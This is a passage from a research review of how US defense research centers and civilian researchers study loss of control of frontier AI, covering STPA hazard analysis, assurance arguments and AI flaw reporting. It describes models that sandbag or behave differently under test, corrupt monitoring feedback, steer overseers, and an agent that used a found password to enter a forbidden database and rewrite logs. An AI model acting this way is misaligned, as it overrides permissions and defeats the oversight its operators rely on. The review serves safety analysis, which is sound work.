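The engineers also disagree about how much to rely on numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West want quantified thresholds. Roel Dobbe, in a summary of his work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, recommends moving from a probabilistic view to a system-theoretic one, in which designers assume that the AI will fail and show how they would cope. An agency could combine the two by setting a numerical failure limit for a shutdown mechanism and analyzing the rest of the system structurally. But safety engineering has no standard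 for frontier models that the military could adopt as is.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard-analysis method built on STAMP. A variant called STPA-Sec uses the same steps to look for attacks as well as accidents. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes how the SEI tried STPA-Sec in a wargame about a drone swarm that patrols a base's perimeter under one human operator. A blue team used STPA-Sec to defend the swarm, while a red team used a modified version to plan attacks.

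The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Both teams listed the same four, though the defenders put lives first and the attackers put information first: death or injury, loss of equipment or property, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information. Analysts then list hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. For example, a drone flying too close to the ground is in a hazardous state, and the loss occurs if it crashes.

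In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The operator tells an AI agent what the swarm should do. The agent issues mission commands, flight-control software steers the drones, and a computer-vision model reports what it detects. Status reports and alerts go back to the operator.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions. For each command or signal in the diagram, analysts consider four possibilities: it doesn't come when needed, it comes when it would cause harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. In the exercise, one unsafe control action was a drone issuing no alert when an unidentified person was present. An alert that arrives after the intruder has reached the fence could be just as dangerous, even though no part of the system has failed.

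Finally, analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur, and designers add constraints to prevent them. In STPA-Sec, the scenarios include deliberate attacks. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent, so one fix may prevent both. This is perhaps the best argument for applying the method to misaligned models. A barrier that stops an intruder from changing the drones' orders may also stop a misaligned agent from changing them.

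### What the drone exercise found

The red team devised 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the defenders' system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 succeeded at least in part. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks and prepare for them. This holds for the 10 attacks the defenders foresaw, but the exercise can't show how much STPA-Sec helped because no comparison team worked without it. The outcomes were also partly a matter of judgment, and for at least one attack the researchers concluded that only practical testing could show whether the defense would hold.

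The most striking omission came in the first step, when the defenders missed a hazard the attackers had listed, "Drone becomes uncontrollable". This hazard concerns control of a vehicle, not of a general-purpose AI system, but omitting a hazard matters for the same reason in both cases. Teams derive unsafe actions and scenarios from their list of hazards, so no later step is sure to recover one they left out. The damage may have been limited here, since an uncontrollable drone would probably also fly too close to something, which the defenders did list. A second team's separate analysis caught the gap, which is a good reason to run such exercises.

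The SEI had been working on STPA for language models for at least two years by then. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, January 2024) analyzed a question-answering assistant for military planners, whose orders can run to more than 100 pages. The work, funded by the Department of Defense, identified 17 unsafe control actions, including a model giving a non-factual answer, a model revealing information it should not share, and a person failing to oversee the output. Schulker compared these actions with the available ways of measuring language models and found nothing in the research literature that helped with cyber and information security risks.

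Schulker opened that talk with Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment, so the SEI knew of research on deceptive models early, but his analysis doesn't treat deception separately. A lie and an honest mistake would both count as non-factual answers, and his example remedies are data curation, automated testing and regular retraining. These make sense for mistakes, but the sleeper agents' hidden behavior survived further safety training.

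The Software Engineering Institute continued to promote STPA in a 2025 podcast episode, *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, which describes the method as "uniquely suitable" for the complexity of AI. Walsh and Schulker's *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025) discusses a companion method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). Investigators use CAST after an accident and have applied it to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

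Others in and around defense research also use these methods. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023), from the Aerospace Corporation, analyzes a language-processing system. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies STPA-based security to an AI data center, but it plans for an attack by a foreign state, not for a model inside the data center escaping its operators' control.

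### Civilian studies of loss of control

Civilian researchers have extended the analysis from outside attackers to the model itself. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) start by observing that STAMP already treats every accident as a loss of control in some sense. They then examine how each part of the control loop could fail in the simplest arrangement, where people control a system that contains an advanced AI.

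The argument relies heavily on STPA's concept of a process model, meaning the controller's beliefs about the system under control. A pilot who thinks the autopilot is on when it is off has a flawed process model, and so does an operator who wrongly believes that tests have shown an AI to be aligned. In one of the paper's scenarios, the AI behaves well during evaluation and pursues its own aims when it is less likely to be caught. In another, it deliberately underperforms in tests, so its operators build safeguards for a weaker system. Misalignment and deception therefore fit into STPA's existing categories, as facts about the system that the controller has got wrong.

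Other scenarios need no deception. People may see that they should shut a system down but refuse because their organization depends on it. They may relax a safeguard after a year in which only luck prevented an incident. Or the AI may act too fast for them to respond. These are familiar problems in military organizations, and a test of the model alone would not reveal any of them.

Barrett and colleagues' framework covers only the period when a system is in operation. They don't try to solve alignment or say whether anyone should build more capable systems. They also exclude interactions among several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, and arrangements in which an AI helps or replaces the human controller. Many of the military uses that worry CNAS would fall under those exclusions. They tried the framework on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats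 in chat messages, and they call it an open question whether the framework would work for human-level or superhuman AI.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study a more concrete case, that of coding agents working inside the companies that develop them. They define "loss of control" as a situation in which the company can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a generic AI company's safeguards from public documents and applied three methods from systems safety.

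A review of the published safety rules found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Nobody was named as responsible for four important tasks, including the authority to pause or restrict a system. The documents named someone who could expand an AI's deployment but nobody who could scale it back. Companies may have such people without saying so, as the researchers note, but outsiders cannot check.

Using STPA, the researchers found that a security team might correctly decide to shut down an agent but act too late, because the warning sat in a queue or the approval took too long. A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to trace how ordinary variations in people's work combine. With it, the researchers found ways that safeguards could gradually weaken without anything breaking. Staff might add exceptions to permissions and delete alarms that never go off. The company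 might switch to a stronger model while its monitors remain tuned to the old one. The agent might write more and more of the code and tests, until reviewers are judging its work against standards it helped create.

Mylius also used STPA on an AI company's internal agent and found human and organizational causes that a purely technical review might miss, such as security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers object. STPA need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects, and correcting them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Those incidents were service reliability failures, however, and no study has yet shown that STPA prevented a loss of control.

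The civilian literature is also small and closely connected. Fillingham worked on both of the larger studies, and both thank Mylius for advice. Carlucci and colleagues relied on a language model to propose loss scenarios, which they say could skew the set they considered. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to evade monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues also explain that the numerical thresholds Khlaaf and Myers West want are not feasible for loss of control, because there is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to cause one.

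### When the system can model its overseers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) requires a diagram of who controls what. In most of the industries that developed the method, the controlled system, such as a chemical reactor, may behave unexpectedly but cannot understand how it is controlled. A frontier model can read its instructions, infer how people monitor it and perhaps choose its behavior accordingly.

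People can do all of this too, which gives defenders of the method a good initial answer. Barrett and colleagues point out that organizations already contain members who understand the rules, hide things and sometimes act maliciously. A chief executive controls thousands of employees who together know far more than any one person. STPA-Sec also assumes an adversary who studies the system. So the method doesn't require the controlled party to be ignorant or honest, and an analyst can write "the agent gives false feedback" as a scenario and design against it.

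The drone exercise shows how much harder that design task becomes. The red team saw the defenders' system only from the outside, yet every function it inferred existed in the real design. If a few people can reconstruct a control structure that way, a capable agent working inside one, with access to its documents and error messages, may well do better. If so, keeping the safeguards secret would offer little protection. Trained defenders failed to foresee 11 of 21 human attacks, so they should expect to miss some of the routes an expert hacking model could find. The password in the old file, for example, opened a route that probably appeared on nobody's diagram.

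Feedback is a deeper problem. A fuel gauge breaks for reasons unrelated to the fuel, and a second gauge will usually expose the error. A misaligned agent, however, might give false readings exactly when accurate ones would lead to its shutdown, and it might corrupt every channel it can reach. Barrett and colleagues describe an agent that refuses a command by claiming that its real controller is an impostor. They also raise "control inversion", in which the AI uses its understanding of the people in charge to steer them.

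Analysts can use STPA to identify where operators need information that the agent cannot alter, such as network records on a separate machine. This would have helped in the version of the logistics case where the agent rewrites the logs. But those records show what the agent did, and operators may also need to know what it will do after they give it more authority, which requires evidence about the model itself. Analysts can write the constraint "operators must know whether the agent behaves differently under test", which states the problem that Apollo and CNAS raise, but STPA has no procedure for solving it.

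The method therefore works best when the agent has few permissions and the operators have independent sources of information and time to intervene. Under those conditions, an agency can contain a model without understanding its goals, which is more than some accounts of misalignment suggest. Each condition weakens as the agent gains access, skill and speed. Barrett and colleagues accept that at the extreme there may be no workable control structure. They argue that the analysis would still be useful, because it could show designers that they should not build the system. Acting on that result requires someone with the power to stop the system from being built, and Carlucci and colleagues could not find such a role in the AI companies' published rules.

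No experiment has yet tested the method against a capable model that is trying to get around it. In the SEI exercise, the AI agent was part of the system being defended, and the opponents were people outside the base. A direct test would use the same base and drones but have the red team play the agent, with its permissions, instructions and view of the operator.

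## What IDA and CNA have published

Neither the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) nor CNA appears to have published a report on losing control of frontier models, though the evidence for this is weak. General searches of the web and a large preprint archive found no such report, but the search terms did not include the phrase "loss of control". The searches also did not cover either center's full publication list or the Defense Technical Information Center, the military's archive of research reports, which could well hold a relevant study.

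Both centers have published on related problems, mostly between 2017 and 2021 and mostly about autonomous weapons and vehicles. IDA's analysts studied how testers could justify trusting these systems, while CNA's studied how the Navy could use them without killing people by mistake or starting a war. Some of their proposals would apply quite well to a misaligned frontier model, although they were not writing about one.

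### General-purpose models at IDA

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) says it studies general-purpose models and aims to keep its testing in step with research on large language models "and the rest of the AI frontier". It designs tests, attacks systems to find their weaknesses, and performs "interpretability analyses of AI architectures and outputs" for government agencies. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, and it is one of the few ways to look for a goal that a model conceals. Anthropic used it to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

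IDA lists these services but gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether its analysts look for hidden goals or for simpler faults, such as an image classifier confusing trucks with tanks. Its benchmarks for generative models raise the same doubt. IDA tailors them to "specific use cases", and a benchmark for summarizing intelligence reports might count factual errors but not record whether the model opened files it had no permission to read.

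IDA also uses frontier models as tools in wargames to improve planning for future conflicts, and it tunes language models to extract information from specialized documents. A wargame could reveal a lot about a model's judgment, but only if the analysts also study the model's behavior.

*Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) gives a more detailed public example, on document work. It introduces OnPrem.LLM, a free toolkit that lets researchers at IDA and similar centers run language models on their own computers, including on networks with no outside connection. In the demonstrations, models summarize the annual defense authorization act by technology, sort public comments into categories, and find which parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation are based on a statute. Sorting comments by hand can take weeks, and Maiya says a model does it in minutes. Maiya reports no error rates for any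 of these tasks.

Maiya lists three risks: models may state falsehoods confidently, analysts may rely on them too much, and sensitive data may leak through commercial cloud services. The remedies are automated checks of outputs against the source text, expert review of riskier tasks, and local hosting. These precautions are sensible for reading documents, where the usual harm is a bad summary. But the toolkit can also build agents that carry out complex tasks using tools, including ones the user writes. Someone could use it to build a logistics agent like the one that broke into the supply database. None of the three risks covers an agent that takes an action its operators had ruled out.

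This omission is understandable, since Maiya was writing a short introduction for researchers with little programming experience, not a safety evaluation. Maiya recommends local hosting to protect data, but it may also help with containment, because a model on an isolated network has fewer places to copy itself to.

### Machines with too many states to test

IDA's closest public work to loss of control is an older paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018). The Pentagon's office for developmental testing wanted to know how to judge the decisions of autonomous machines, and the paper explained why the office's usual methods would fail.

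The difficulty is partly the number of situations to test. Anti-lock brakes pump when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, which testers can check thoroughly. A more advanced machine combines many sensors, keeps a model of its surroundings and works out its own courses of action, so it could be in far more situations. Even 40 yes-or-no conditions combine in about a trillion ways. Testing a sample doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in service, even without an enemy trying to bring about the rare ones. If the machine keeps learning after the military fields it, testers may not even be able to predict which states it could reach.

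Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers cannot tell from mission scores alone whether a machine's decisions are dependable, and that they need to see how it reached each one. The researchers divide a decision into perceiving, reasoning and choosing an action. If a patrol drone ignores an intruder, it may have failed to see the person, seen them but judged them harmless, or recognized the threat and chosen the wrong response. The drone behaves the same way in all three cases, but each fault needs a different repair. The researchers therefore want instruments that record the machine's internal steps, along with "new characterizations of what proper cognition looks like from the inside".

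At least one defense center made much the same complaint about defense testing eight years before CNAS and Apollo did, in a paper for the office responsible for the tests, so defense researchers don't think only in terms of finished tasks. IDA's scheme also covers the logistics agent, which correctly perceived that it lacked permission to change the database, reasoned well about how to get around this, and then selected an action its operators had forbidden.

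The scheme is harder to apply when the machine can mislead the people examining it. OpenAI compared GPT-5's written reasoning with its answers, which is the kind of check Sparrow and colleagues had in mind, but it works only if the written reasoning reflects the model's real reasoning. Unlike a drone's record of what its camera detected, a language model's account of its own reasoning might differ from what drove its choice.

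Sparrow and colleagues also identify hazards that could make it harder for people to stop the harm. Machine decisions "may prove too rapid or too remote for adequate human oversight", and machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps all at once, which they call "coherent failures". A fault shared by every drone could disable a whole force before anyone recognized the pattern. CNAS has since raised the same concern about agencies that all depend on one frontier model. In the IDA paper, though, people lose oversight because of speed or distance, not because the machine prevents them from regaining it, as a model that copied itself or altered its logs would.

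### Arguments in place of exhaustive tests

If testers can't try every situation, officials need another basis for approving a system. Sparrow and colleagues cite explosives and propellants as an example. The military fields weapons containing them after analysts establish that the chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million, or one in 10 million. Testing alone could not feasibly demonstrate rates that low, so analysts combine many kinds of evidence to argue that the weapon is safe enough.

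IDA developed this approach for autonomous systems over several years. In a 2019 research note, IDA called it "evidence-based licensure" and described it as an extension of what safety and cybersecurity reviewers already do. The defense department has bodies that certify the safety of weapons, lasers and software, but IDA found their work poorly integrated with system development and other testing. IDA warned that integrating all of this work would be a major cultural and organizational challenge.

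The clearest statement of what such an argument has to prove comes from one of the 2018 paper's researchers. According to Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it will "dependably not do undesirable things".
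3. The people it is meant to work with will dependably employ it correctly.

The second condition in IDA's public definition is broad enough to rule out misaligned behavior such as deception, sabotage and resistance to shutdown. It matches, word for word, the phrase from the defense department's testing guidebook that Apollo relies on when it treats misalignment as a failure of reliability. The guidebook may have taken the phrase from IDA, or both may have taken it from an older source. It is unclear whether anyone at IDA tests frontier models for misaligned behavior.

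Tate separates trustworthiness from assurance, which requires the responsible officials to have enough justified confidence to approve a particular use. A bridge may be strong enough for a truck before anyone can prove it. Tate thinks machine learning is at that stage, because developers can build systems more easily than they can find out how far to trust them. The military must then either field systems of unknown trustworthiness or limit itself to uses for which it has good evidence. CNAS describes a similar choice between giving a model more access and restricting it because nobody can verify its goals.

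One of Tate's examples describes an earlier, human version of the test-awareness problem. AI systems for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. Researchers attributed the difference to the "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Frontier models now create a second version of this effect, so testers would have to watch for it in both the operator and the model.

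IDA's *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019) explains how to plan the testing by working backward from the claim officials need to believe. Analysts ask what argument would support the claim, what evidence the argument requires, what measurements would provide that evidence, and what instruments could take those measurements. For the logistics agent, the claim might be that it never exceeds its permissions. The evidence would include a complete record of its logins, and the instrument would be a log on a machine the agent can't reach.

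Analysts would probably be unable to complete the last step for the claim that a model behaves the same when it suspects a test, because they lack an instrument for it. But the official would at least see exactly which part of the case is missing.

In September 2019, IDA's framework became available as the basis of a Defense Acquisition University course that introduces the department's acquisition staff to testing autonomous systems. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), the first part of a two-part roadmap for the test community, addresses how to assess whether AI and autonomous systems are effective. IDA therefore has a way to teach testers about misalignment if it chooses to.

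### CNA's safety plan for the Navy

CNA's closest work to this topic is *AI Safety* (Lewis 2019), a plan for the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations. It opens with the *Terminator* films, in which the Department of Defense tries to shut down a self-aware system called Skynet, and Skynet defends itself by launching nuclear missiles at Russia. This is loss of control in the sense used for frontier AI, but Lewis sets it aside, writing that the department "could not build a SKYNET system even if it wished to".

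The argument depends on a distinction between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI does one well-defined job and can't adapt if the problem changes even slightly. General AI would adapt to new and undefined problems and might far exceed people at many tasks. Lewis wrote that experts considered general AI decades away, if possible at all, and that the Navy would use narrow AI. He adds in a footnote that the risks of general AI should not be downplayed but belong in "a separate discussion on future threats".

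That was a reasonable way to limit a Navy plan in 2019, but frontier models have since made the distinction hard to apply. A model that summarizes intelligence, writes code and drafts supply plans is not narrow in Lewis's sense, and the department already uses such models widely. The separate discussion is therefore due, but no known public CNA work addresses it.

The plan follows a standard risk-management cycle of establishing the context, identifying, evaluating and addressing the risks, and monitoring the results. Lewis wants to prevent accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces, unintended escalation, and collisions. Lewis traces these to three general weaknesses of AI ("fairness and bias", "unpredictability and unexplainability", and "cyber security and tampering") and to decision aids and autonomous systems, two naval uses that add their own risks.

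Unpredictability is the general weakness closest to loss of control. Lewis notes that the engineers behind AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, could not foresee its moves, and asks what would happen if a military system unexpectedly sent an aircraft across a contested border. The plan offers little on how to prevent this beyond joining a Pentagon research project on explainable AI and working with universities and companies. The only general weakness it discusses in detail is fairness, which was the biggest concern about AI at that year's United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

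Lewis's account of tampering has held up better. Lewis warns that an adversary who corrupts the training data could build hidden features into a system without anyone noticing. Anthropic later did something similar to its own models in the sleeper agent experiment. The CNA plan thus covers a model with a concealed flaw, but only if an enemy put it there. A model that acquired a bad goal by accident would need the same kind of inspection, but there would be no signs of an intruder for a security team to find.

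The plan comes closest to discussing misalignment in its treatment of decision aids, which filter information and recommend actions to a commander. Lewis warns that such a system lacks a sense of what matters to the mission and what human values allow. If it learns by watching people, it could also "learn the wrong things". Lewis means human biases and bad habits, but the robotic arm that fooled its trainers also learned the wrong thing.

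Lewis is more concerned about how people respond to the machine. In a Georgia Tech experiment described in the plan, 40 people followed a robot labeled as an emergency guide through an unfamiliar building. The robot went the wrong way, moved in circles or shut down. When an emergency then seemed to break out, they all followed it anyway. In the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18, the operator approved the machine's recommendation to fire without independently checking the available information. Lewis wants "Goldilocks" trust, neither too much nor too little, and recommends regular experiments to find the right division of work between people and machines. This also matters for frontier models, because requiring a person's approval does little good if the person approves almost everything.

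Lewis describes nine ways to reduce the risk of an unintended attack by an autonomous weapon. A port's defenders could warn an approaching boat, try to disable it before using lethal force, or position sensors to give themselves more time to decide. Commanders could switch a system to a less autonomous mode, or let an unmanned vehicle take more risk by moving closer to identify a target. Most of these measures would work whatever caused the machine's mistake, and in that way they resemble the access limits that agencies place on frontier models.

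One of the nine deals directly with a loss of communication. If jamming cuts the link between an autonomous weapon and its operator, a preset routine can send the weapon to a chosen location or give it a secondary mission. This remedy assumes that the weapon will follow its routine, which is fair for a vehicle running fixed software. Astra's lapses in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises show why the assumption would be weaker for an agent built on a frontier model.

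Lewis also recognized that the Navy could not study the technology's deeper risks alone. In 2010, the five largest US technology companies spent six times as much on research as the government spent on information technology research. By 2018, they spent 15 times as much. Lewis compares this to the early years of nuclear weapons, when civilians held most of the knowledge needed for safety. The plan calls for close work with industry and universities, a leadership board to examine AI's uses and risks, and a single point of responsibility for managing those risks.

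Lewis answers the expected objection that safety would slow the Navy down with the example of special operations forces in Afghanistan. After they re-examined their targeting to reduce civilian casualties, they harmed fewer civilians and also succeeded in more missions, because the same weaknesses had been causing both civilian casualties and failed missions. The example is good evidence against the assumption that safety always reduces effectiveness. But it concerns human targeting procedures, and a commander who takes permissions away from a capable AI agent may well get less work out of it.

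### CNA's other work on AI

CNA published several reports on AI in the few years before the Navy plan. Its archived list of AI publications contains ten reports and, according to the list, more are available to government officials with the right credentials. Andrew Ilachinski's *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, from January 2017, surveys the state of AI and robotics and what they might mean for autonomous weapons. Another report, on the opportunities and challenges of AI and autonomy, identifies four gaps in the military's preparations. One is that the military underestimates the "fundamental unpredictability of autonomous systems". IDA researchers cited Ilachinski in 2018 on how little theory existed to guide the design of teams of people and machines.

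Several of the ten reports concern control in the sense of control over weapons. *Redefining Human Control* draws on recent US operations to argue that people should control the use of force at more points than just the decision to fire. *AI and Autonomy in War* discusses common fears about military AI, including speculation that it could end the world. A report for US Fleet Forces Command examines how unmanned vessels and aircraft might affect escalation, a subject CNA later studied for nuclear operations.

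CNA's podcast *AI with AI*, hosted by Andy Ilachinski, covers breakthroughs in AI and their military implications. Its many episodes may well have included discussion of misalignment or loss of control. But the commentators give their own views, which CNA says do not necessarily reflect its position or its sponsors', so the podcast would not count as CNA research.

The only CNA publication on AI found from 2024 or later is a brief November 2025 description of its Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. CNA says the center helps national and homeland security officials "plan, implement, and evaluate their use of AI". The description does not mention frontier models, agents or loss of control. Evaluating how an agency uses AI could include all three, but CNA gives no public example.

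## What Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute have published

Most of IDA's and CNA's relevant work predates the military's wide use of language models. Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI have published on these models more recently, and some SEI researchers discuss misalignment by name.

Searches found no public report from either center devoted to losing control of frontier models. The searches covered Lincoln's work on AI assurance and language-model testing, and the SEI's work on incident response, flaw reporting and red teaming. They did not combine either center's name with the phrase "loss of control" or include the SEI insider threat center's publications, so they may have missed a relevant report.

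### Lincoln's review of language models

In February 2026, Lincoln Laboratory published *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy* (Hou and Lax, 2026), a technical report on what can go wrong when armed forces and security agencies use language models. The report reviews recent research and was sponsored by the Air Force Artificial Intelligence Accelerator, a program the Air Force runs with MIT.

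They describe four weaknesses. Language models tend toward escalatory reasoning, favoring steps that would intensify a conflict. The models also show "cultural misalignment", a mismatch between their assumptions and those of the people they deal with. The other two are "semantic manipulation", in which wording distorts meaning, and "dual-use ambiguity", in which the same ability can serve harmless or hostile purposes.

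Cultural misalignment differs from misalignment in the sense used for frontier AI. A model that misjudges how an allied government will react to a blunt warning may still be pursuing the goal its operators set.

The evidence comes from conflict simulations and models of coalition planning. Hou and Lax conclude that a language model may default to aggressive or biased answers when a situation is ambiguous. This is a serious weakness in a military adviser, because commanders in a crisis rarely know what the other side intends.

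Hou and Lax expect these tendencies to strain alliances, distort decisions and undermine trust in operations that use AI. For example, if a planning aid mistook an ally's cautious reply for a refusal, a headquarters might plan without that ally. They recommend training that accounts for different cultures, rigorous checks of the models' output, and intermediaries between the models and their users.

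Such safeguards suit a model that gives advice, because a person who reads a draft plan before anyone acts on it has time to catch an error. The logistics agent that broke into the supply database changed the data directly, so there was no draft to check. In their abstract, Hou and Lax attribute the bad outputs to ambiguity and bias, and they don't mention models that hide their aims or resist correction. The review concerns general-purpose models, but the faults it describes are mostly reliability problems.

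Some of these faults may also be fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that repeated a recent study's wargame with two simple, non-technical changes. Escalation fell substantially throughout the game. If users can correct much of this tendency without retraining the model, it is very different from loss of control, although one wargame can't show how a model would behave in a real crisis.

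### Lincoln's other work on AI

Many of the AI systems that MIT Lincoln Laboratory publicizes are built for one narrow task. Its *Sensors and AI heighten security in public spaces nationwide* describes software that searches surveillance video, a scanner for hidden weapons, and ACAS Xr, a collision-avoidance system for helicopters. Lincoln's researchers predict that ACAS Xr will reduce the risk of a midair collision by more than 95 percent. They can make this forecast because the system has a single task and aircraft move in well-understood ways, but nobody can yet make a similar forecast for a general-purpose agent.

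One of the projects could help contain an AI model, although Lincoln did not design it for AI. The FBI wanted to disrupt a botnet, a network of infected routers, cameras and similar devices that an attacker controls remotely. Lincoln's engineers validated software patches on 300 emulated devices within two weeks. If a model copied itself onto poorly protected machines that its operators could not reach, responders might need to work across many kinds of device at a similar pace.

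Language models were much more prominent at MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *7th RAAINS Workshop* (2026), a four-day meeting in March on AI for national security. The workshop devoted one day to generative and agentic AI. Two Lincoln researchers spoke about evaluating trade-offs between performance and trustworthiness in generative models. Other speakers presented work on teams of people and AI agents in cyber operations, and on language-model agents that use tools. Lincoln therefore works on agents as well as models that only answer questions, but the program doesn't show how much those agents can do without a person's approval.

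Some of the most relevant work is classified. Lincoln's Ben Miller gave a talk on security assessments of open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The talk was part of a session on AI red teaming open only to people cleared for especially sensitive intelligence. Outsiders can't tell whether the assessments included a search for concealed behavior, like the trigger in Anthropic's sleeper agents, or were limited to ordinary hacking.

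No title in the program mentions misalignment, deception or loss of control. A session on "human control" dealt with swarms and teams of robots. The "Frontier AI Revolution" session was mainly company talks, including one from Amazon on speeding up the department's work and one from Microsoft on finding battery materials.

Lincoln has also supported research on the inner workings of large models. Harvey Mudd College's *Using Topology to Characterize and Interpret Large AI Models* (2026) describes a 2025–26 project in which five students worked with two Lincoln liaisons. One of the team's tasks was to work out what topological features (features of shape) extracted from text mean linguistically. The project's stated aim was to make AI trustworthy and reliable. Better tools for interpreting models might eventually help testers find a hidden goal, but that is more a hope for the field than a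 purpose of this project.

None of the public Lincoln work found from 2025 and 2026 directly concerns a model acting against its operators' intent.

### The SEI's response team for AI

The SEI has run the CERT Coordination Center, the world's first computer security incident response team, since 1988. In August 2023, it launched a counterpart for AI, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which became fully operational that October. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes the team's purpose as "to help ensure the safe and effective development and use of AI" and lists defense and critical infrastructure as its most important areas.

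The team defines a vulnerability more narrowly. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, explained the definition at a 2024 security conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It includes traditional software flaws, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning (such as inputs designed to fool a model), and flaws that allow attacks combining the two. For example, faulty code on the graphics processors that run a model might leak memory, letting an attacker read sensitive data.

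All of this assumes that the danger comes from an attacker. In the logistics case, the forgotten password would count as a vulnerability because an intruder could use it. The agent's use of the password without permission fits the definition less well. McIlvenny and her colleague Gregory Touhill listed "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" as one lesson from the team's first six months. This is a useful reminder for AI researchers who overlook ordinary security, but it doesn't easily cover danger that comes from the model itself.

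Someone who finds a flaw can report it through a form on CERT's website. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the form with 11 other reporting systems. CERT's form accepts only vulnerabilities, has 13 required fields and is one of three that allow anonymous reports.

Reports go into VINCE, the platform CERT uses to coordinate its response. Specialists from CERT and AISIRT review the reports that concern AI. If a flaw warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build the model into their products. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a shared catalog of known flaws.

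This coordination matters because many products may share the same weakness. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper led by two SEI researchers, describes a flaw that let outsiders extract a model's training data. The finders told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw, which better coordination might have prevented. Products built on the same model could also share a misaligned tendency, so the SEI's procedure would be valuable for misalignment too if the team accepted such reports.

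It is unclear how many reports AISIRT has handled, or whether any concerned a model's own conduct. McIlvenny and Touhill's account of the first six months includes general lessons but no case count. They found that AI flaws occur throughout a system, that complexity makes them hard to diagnose, and that tools for finding them were not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least 20 percent of the team's structure to change.

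### Reporting misaligned behavior through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a newer reporting system, accepts a much wider range of problems. The open-source website turns a single report into a standard file and can send it to many organizations. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern University, Harvard and the AI company Hugging Face led the project, drawing on feedback from 49 experts, and released it on July 1, 2026. Longpre and Appel had already called for shared reporting standards and legal protection for outside researchers in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

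The SEI advised on cybersecurity practice and connected the system to CERT. McIlvenny and the software engineer Greg Strom coauthored the FLARE-AI paper, and Strom did the back-end work linking the website to VINCE, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. McIlvenny argues that people who find a problem in one model usually don't check whether other vendors' products share it. The SEI could use VINCE to check this.

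FLARE-AI accepts reports of misaligned behavior, although it has no opening question about misalignment. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require an attack or actual harm, and an agent that ignored its permissions would qualify.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The website does not accept reports about such material and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. It classifies every other report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, based on the answers to the first two questions.

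The question about bad intent is hard to answer for a case like the logistics agent. Nobody attacked the database, but an attacker could exploit an agent that uses any password it finds, so a careful reporter might well answer yes. The report would then probably go forward as a security incident. If the reporter answered no, the report would probably count as a real-world incident.

That answer could affect whether the SEI receives the report. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the type of flaw, with CERT for security vulnerabilities and incident databases for harm that has already happened. Reporters can change the selection and send a purely behavioral problem to CERT. AISIRT would then have to decide whether it met the team's definition of a vulnerability.

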